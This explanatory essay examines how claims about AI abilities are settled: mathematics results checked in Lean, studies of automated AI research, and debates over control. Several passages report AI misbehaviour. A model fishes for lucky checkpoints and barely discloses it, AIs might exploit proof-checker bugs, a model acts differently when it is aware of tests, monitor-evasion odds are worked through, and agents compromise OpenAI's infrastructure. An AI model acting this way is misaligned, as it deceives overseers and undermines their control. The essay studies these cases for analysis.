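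The lengths of time are unreliable too. If a design claim first made in 2015 takes 50 years to settle, it can't be counted as a 50-year dispute until 2065. Some of the dates are also matters of judgement, especially for machine translation, which improved gradually and had no single decisive demonstration like the 1908 flights at Le Mans.

Effect claims that drew little attention are also missing. The superconductor claims first made by Djurek in 1990, Thapa in 2018 and Zen in 2020 are still unsettled, and none attracted as many replication attempts as LK-99. Adding these three to the seven dated effect claims raises the median settlement time from eight months to more than three years.

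## Which claims about what AI cannot do have been settled, and by what evidence?

Since 2020, critics have said that language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of text, could not do arithmetic, reason or produce new mathematics. How quickly each claim was settled depended largely on whether anyone could say what evidence would count against it.

| Claim | What would count against it | Status in December 2026 |
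|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text cannot do simple arithmetic (2020) | Correct sums that it had not memorised | Refuted in 2020 |
| A model can only stitch together text it has seen (a common reading of a 2021 paper) | A solution to an open problem | Refuted in May 2026 |
| Reasoning models have a fundamental limit on complex puzzles (2025) | Success on harder puzzles, or another explanation for the failures | Revised |
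| A model does not understand what it writes (2020) | No agreed test | Undecided |

### Arithmetic and parrots

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text is only the form of language. They also made a testable prediction that no pure language model could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", which OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed to do. At about the same time, OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3. Given a few examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. OpenAI found fewer than 1% of a sample of those three-digit sums in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them.

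This refuted the prediction, but not the argument about meaning. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that puts words together "without any reference to meaning". Taken literally, the phrase is about whether there is meaning behind the words, and it is hard to think of any output that would count against it. Many people took it to imply that a model could never produce anything new, which a new theorem would refute.

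### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a test of "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ordinary mathematics questions may appear in a model's training data, so the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly.

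On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but that the models still meet "the same fundamental limitations".

In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *N* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and one mistake meant failure. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, but the ten-disk puzzle only about once in 29,000. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden collapse, as it would in a long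 sequence of mechanosynthesis steps, so the collapse doesn't show that the model's method stopped working at some size.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked the AI model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The reply made three objections, some of which hold up better than others.

One proposed explanation, that the models ran out of room to write their answers, can account for only some of their failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, a 15-disk solution would need more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the Apple team allowed. But a ten-disk solution needs only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size.

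Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a boat that holds three, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. However, a leading model also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

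The best objection was that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. The model that failed at the river puzzle's 11 crossings could reliably write out the 31 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved by repeating one short rule, while the river puzzle requires searching among moves that may turn out to be wrong. Models could also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, but that program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning.

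Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Madrid repeated two of the puzzles that July. Their models still had trouble at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so lack of room was not the whole explanation. The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when solutions existed, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests. That many pairs can cross only in a boat with at least four seats, and then a simple repeating pattern works.

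"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, found a real weakness in the models of the time, which often made mistakes when they carried out a long procedure without running code. But calling the weakness "fundamental" also makes a claim about models that nobody had built yet, and tests on four puzzles could not support that claim. Simon Newcomb made the same kind of mistake about flying machines.

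### What a score measures

A model may fail a test only because the prompt was poor. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one model's accuracy rose from about 18% to 79%. A low score is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers have tried hard to raise it.

A high score can also mislead, because a model may have seen the answers in training. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models' scores hardly dropped. Another Apple team found a different weakness that year by adding irrelevant remarks to similar problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis. They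 had been scoring well on the standard problems without reliably working out what they had to calculate.

The research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to avoid some of these problems. Mathematicians wrote new questions for it and kept most of them private. Each question has a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. That month AI systems also reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of Christiano and Yudkowsky's wager. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch had declared it saturated, meaning too easy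 to distinguish the best models.

AI can clearly answer such questions now. A sceptic could still object that a model can sometimes guess a final answer without being able to prove it, or that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. These objections are much weaker at a score of 97.6% than they were at 5%, but answering them properly requires investigating what the model saw and how it reached its answers. Problems that no human has solved avoid the objection about access, because there is no known answer that could have leaked to the model.

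### From old solutions to new ones

OpenAI's early attempt to show that AI can create new mathematics went badly. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing these problems, called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation" (RoboRhythms, *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*, 2026). The model had found solutions that were already in print. The episode was good evidence for the sceptics' view that models retrieve existing mathematics rather than create new mathematics.

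The view lasted seven more months, until OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that, using what OpenAI describes as ingredients from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics.

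This time Bloom verified the result. In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal. OpenAI had asked for the commentary, but Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto also called the result the only interesting one that AI had so far produced by itself.

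Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, reports that Gowers later noted the model had relied on some highly non-trivial mathematics by humans. This doesn't make the result less original, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work. Gowers thought no human should get the credit for the solution itself.

More results followed quickly. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a theorem about quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described a "complicated mix of feelings" about the theorem, having spent a couple of years on the same problem as a graduate student.

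On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, one of which proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The theorem implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone before the AI proof came out.

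Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, gave her first reactions in text messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and thought many of its citations irrelevant. But she did not think the proof was a copy of earlier work, and few people were better placed to recognise one. She wrote that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

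### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √*n*.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also posted a short outline of the argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline read "like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

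A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Scott Aaronson had predicted on the first day that it would stand. He used the old phrase "stochastic parrots" as a joke in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and then had to explain this to readers who thought he was belittling the models.

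Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. According to Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

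### How a computer checks a proof

A Lean user writes a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how much faster it has become to write such proofs. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right. He and others then spent about 20 work-years turning it into a formal proof. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

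The kernel can accept a proof that proves the wrong thing, so people still have to look at the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives four questions to ask. The checks on the Riemann proof followed them:

1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** Buzzard shows how easily it may not. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined.
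2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. This can take serious hardware. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.
3. **Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
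4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check matters because kernels have had bugs, including some that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an AI do this unless asked. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers used on Alpöge's code.

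### Why a proof settles more than a score

"AI cannot do original mathematics" means that every attempt will fail, so one new theorem proved by an AI refutes it. A test score of 97.6% refutes it only if the questions require original mathematics and the model had not seen the answers. For an open problem, by contrast, mathematicians agreed long before any AI tried it that a solution would be an achievement. A proof that passes checking counts however the model found it, even by a lucky guess.

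Checking a result is also far quicker than finding it. Alpöge and Claude worked for months, and the Lean community checked their result in a day. FrontierMath's hardest tier took 14 months to saturate, and it didn't settle any claim on a particular day.

Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself. He is right that running a checker is not the same as understanding a proof, but anyone can rerun the checker or use a different one. Independently written checkers, like different types of microscope, are unlikely to share the same defect. Collins's regress is less of a problem here because people can test a checker on proofs whose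 validity they already know.

The record so far supports trusting Lean certificates for AI results. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Buzzard counts three of OpenAI's October papers among the failures, all because of one sign error.

A certificate covers only the statements in the code. Buzzard points out that for about 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

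The invariant subspace problem shows why the exact statement of a result matters. A linear operator is like a matrix, but can act on a space with infinitely many dimensions. Every square matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are defined, also maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by an internal Claude model that gives an operator that doesn't. Humans had long ago found such operators on Banach spaces, which are more general, so an error in the formal statement could have meant that the proof established only the older result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, unfolded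 every definition, confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space, and ran three proof checkers on the code.

### How often does it work?

Showing that an AI can do something once doesn't establish how often it succeeds. In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much humans helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the success rate. They chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, allowed no human help, and accepted only proofs or disproofs checked in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

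Two solved problems are enough to refute the claim that AI cannot solve open problems, but a 97% failure rate is good evidence that such problems have not become easy. The budget matters too. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for its September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. This is 50,000 times the amount spent on each Erdős problem.

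AI systems do much better on problems that somebody has recently solved. First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers in October. The best system got nine right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra by itself got seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, got none.

Searches for unusual elliptic curves show another limit. Elliptic curves are given by certain cubic equations, and a curve's rank measures how many independent families of solutions it has in fractions. The record rank had been at least 29 since 2024. In September 2026, Claude beat it within days (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026)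 posted online. Quanta Magazine presented the race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Neither humans nor machines have found out whether ranks can grow forever, though after that autumn few people would confidently predict that an open problem will stay open.

### Moved goalposts

Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. After the Navier–Stokes result, he accused critics of a "neverending shell game", in which they say nobody ever doubted AI could achieve the latest result, then name a new one that would impress them.

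It is fair to accuse someone of changing their standard if they named a test in advance and then ignored the result. The accusation is weaker against critics as a group, because different people set different tests, and together they can look like one person who keeps changing their mind. It is also reasonable to replace a refuted claim with a narrower one, as long as evidence could refute that too. For example, "models make mistakes in long procedures" is a better claim than "models cannot reason". Optimists should meet the same standard, which OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about Erdős problems did not.

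The claim that models don't understand is harder to test, because many who hold it accept that a system might behave perfectly and still understand nothing. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. If that is possible, no proof a model writes or conversation it holds could show that it understands. Others think understanding consists of being able to do such things, in which case models have a good deal of it. Models proving more theorems will not settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about what that would show.

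Some parts of the question are easier to test. People usually expect someone who understands a proof to explain it and say where its ideas came from. First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. Even for the best system, a third of the answers got negative average scores for exposition. These weaknesses may well shrink, but improvement would not change the mind of anyone who agrees with Searle.

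## Which disputes about advanced AI remain open, and what makes them hard to settle?

Three other disputes about advanced AI, unlike the argument over whether models understand, could in principle be settled by evidence. They are whether AI can automate AI research, whether systems far beyond human ability would soon follow if it can, and whether people could keep such systems under control. All three rest on design claims, because nobody has yet built a fully automated researcher.

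### Automating AI research

Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) already do a lot of both. Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI could now automate "a major component of AI R&D". The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself, from a fairly loose prompt.

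Sceptics reply that a researcher also has to decide which questions matter, what would answer them and when to give up on an approach. Five studies from the second half of 2026 tested different parts of the job.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents had finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks its staff delegated that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. However, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks involving inference code, which runs a finished model. If those were the only two kinds of task and researchers raised the share of checks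 from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model received one of eight research problems and proposed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The study compared each model with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Frontier models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

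In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Human researchers had recently published a better method, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. Compared at similar training times, and without the gain from repeated runs, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them.

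In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

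The agents did all the engineering, which most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their initial ideas were sensible and much like the human authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly rated the papers as not good enough, the agents mostly added caveats. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, though the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

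In the fifth study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent also had to choose the question. Its only research input from people was a sentence or two setting the area, and it produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a conference's main track, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody checked those ratings against human reviewers' decisions, so they are weaker evidence than the grades in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

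### Why the studies point in different directions

Some of these studies used older models than others, but that cannot explain all of the disagreement, because results also differed for the same model. Opus 4.8 chose experiments nearly as efficiently as the best expert in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, with a multiplier of 0.84, but Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected the papers it wrote.

One difference between the studies is that Jaffe and Sherburn's models usually got a reliable score within ten minutes of submitting a solution, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score and had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

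Another open dispute is whether AI models can invent new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found that none contained a new component; they only tuned, combined or modified existing ideas. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the problems mainly tested how well solvers chose among known methods. Epoch's October test did require a new method, and the models failed it even though they could measure their progress.

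The dispute therefore depends partly on what drives progress in AI. Agents are already good at much of the work if progress comes mostly from many small improvements that researchers can measure quickly, but they still need to improve a great deal if it depends on occasional new ideas and on knowing when to abandon old ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

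### Feeling faster

A 2025 experiment gives good reason not to trust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 of their tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

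The first study doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, because its tools dated from early 2025 and its participants already knew their code extremely well. In newer data from METR (2026), programmers who returned from that study were about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, and that range also included zero. But between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the new figures may well be too low. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them.

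Companies still rely on self-reports. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, saying that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

### Compounding or bottlenecks

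The second dispute is about what would happen if AI did automate its own research. People who expect very fast progress argue that the gains would compound, because better AI would do better research, which would lead to even better AI.

How fast this would go depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips work in proportion to that efficiency. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the results are as follows:

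| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 2 | About 71% as long | About 20 months |

A modest change in *r* makes the difference between an explosion and near-stagnation. Estimates from past software progress fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle which outcome to expect.

The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, and thinking faster does not produce more chips. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast coding only doubles its speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledges that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a more important limit.

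The best reply to this objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If AI also chose experiments twice as efficiently, the waiting would halve and the project would go four times as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability of runaway progress from better experimental judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and another of their results makes it look less secure. The models were reaching good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

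Other sceptics expect the delay to come after the research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions take years to adopt even very useful inventions. This is a strong argument against sudden economic change, but a much weaker one against fast progress inside a laboratory, which can adopt its own tools immediately.

The best measurement so far comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmark scores since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed, without a controlled experiment,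 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Scores can also rise faster for other reasons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists chance and an unusually large increase in training compute as possible explanations for an earlier jump. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because reasoning models had arrived.

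Even a real doubling in speed fits both theories. Progress should keep accelerating if the gains compound, but speed up once and then level off if computing power is the limit. To tell the theories apart, METR or someone else would have to repeat the measurement over several years while tracking how many chips the company used.

According to METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, agents may match human researchers at challenging, months-long projects within a decade if recent trends hold. In some economic models, automating AI research could then compress many years of progress into months.

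The leaders of AI laboratories give earlier dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Their views deserve attention because they know about unreleased models, but OpenAI's date is a target, not a forecast.

### Keeping control

People who think control is feasible point out that developers can limit an AI system's access to other computers, read its outputs, test it thousands of times and switch it off. A weaker but trusted model can monitor a stronger one, because recognising sabotage is often easier than carrying it out. OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety.

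Their opponents reply that a sufficiently capable system would know about the monitoring and could wait for a good opportunity. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of sabotage attempts. If people shut the system down after the first detection, it has about a 1% chance of success. If they only block the attempt and keep the system running, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Safety therefore depends on how people respond to a warning as well as on the monitor's accuracy. A system that had found the monitor's blind spot would have a higher chance of success in either case.

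METR has measured part of the dispute over control by giving agents a hidden side task and asking another model to spot it. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. If AI improves quickly, the newest system may be much stronger than any model people trust to watch it, so the dispute over control depends partly on the dispute over how fast AI will improve.

Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act deceptively. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

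Optimists and pessimists can both cite what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Optimists can say that people noticed and regained control, while pessimists can say that they noticed only afterwards and that a more capable system might have hidden what it had done. In September, OpenAI wrote that "we do not yet know how" to reach full, safe self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

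### Obstacles to a settlement

Much of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust, much as outsiders did with Ranga Dias's superconductor before they could see his raw data. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model properly because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Outsiders can sometimes use public evidence instead. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. But Epoch relied on AI models to estimate those times.

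Repeating the studies is expensive. The 24 human attempts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test cost about $9,100 each, or roughly $219,000 in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep their problems private, so other groups can't simply rerun the test. Epoch named the method it had asked models to rediscover, but newer models had already learned about it from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, apparently by partly reconstructing the human method from memory, so its score is a poor measure of whether it can invent one.

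Results also depend on how testers set a model up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers let it keep its private reasoning between moves and summarised older moves instead of deleting them. Anyone who believes in a model's abilities can therefore blame a failure on the set-up, as Weber's supporters could blame the detectors. Kirgis and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating one of their experiments with a different model and different software, and they found many of the same failures. That makes a bad set-up a less likely explanation, but a much better set-up might still avoid the failures.

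Companies have money at stake in the answer, and their incentives conflict. Claims of rapid progress attract investors, while claims of modest progress make it easier to argue that existing safeguards are enough. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Independent researchers have biases too. Kirgis and colleagues disclose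 that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

The most direct tests would be dangerous. A company could test whether AI research would keep accelerating by letting an automated laboratory improve itself without limits. Testing whether people can control a system far more capable than they are would require building one. A single escape would refute a claim of control, but it could also do enormous harm. Researchers therefore test weaker models in closed environments and have to argue that the results will carry over to more capable ones.

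Physicists faced a milder version of this problem when they built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Fermi's team had measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles of uranium and graphite, so they could predict the size at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. They also knew that a small share of neutrons emerges seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it. This knowledge let them test the reactor at half a watt. AI researchers have no comparable way to predict when self-improvement would start to run away, or how much time people would have to respond.
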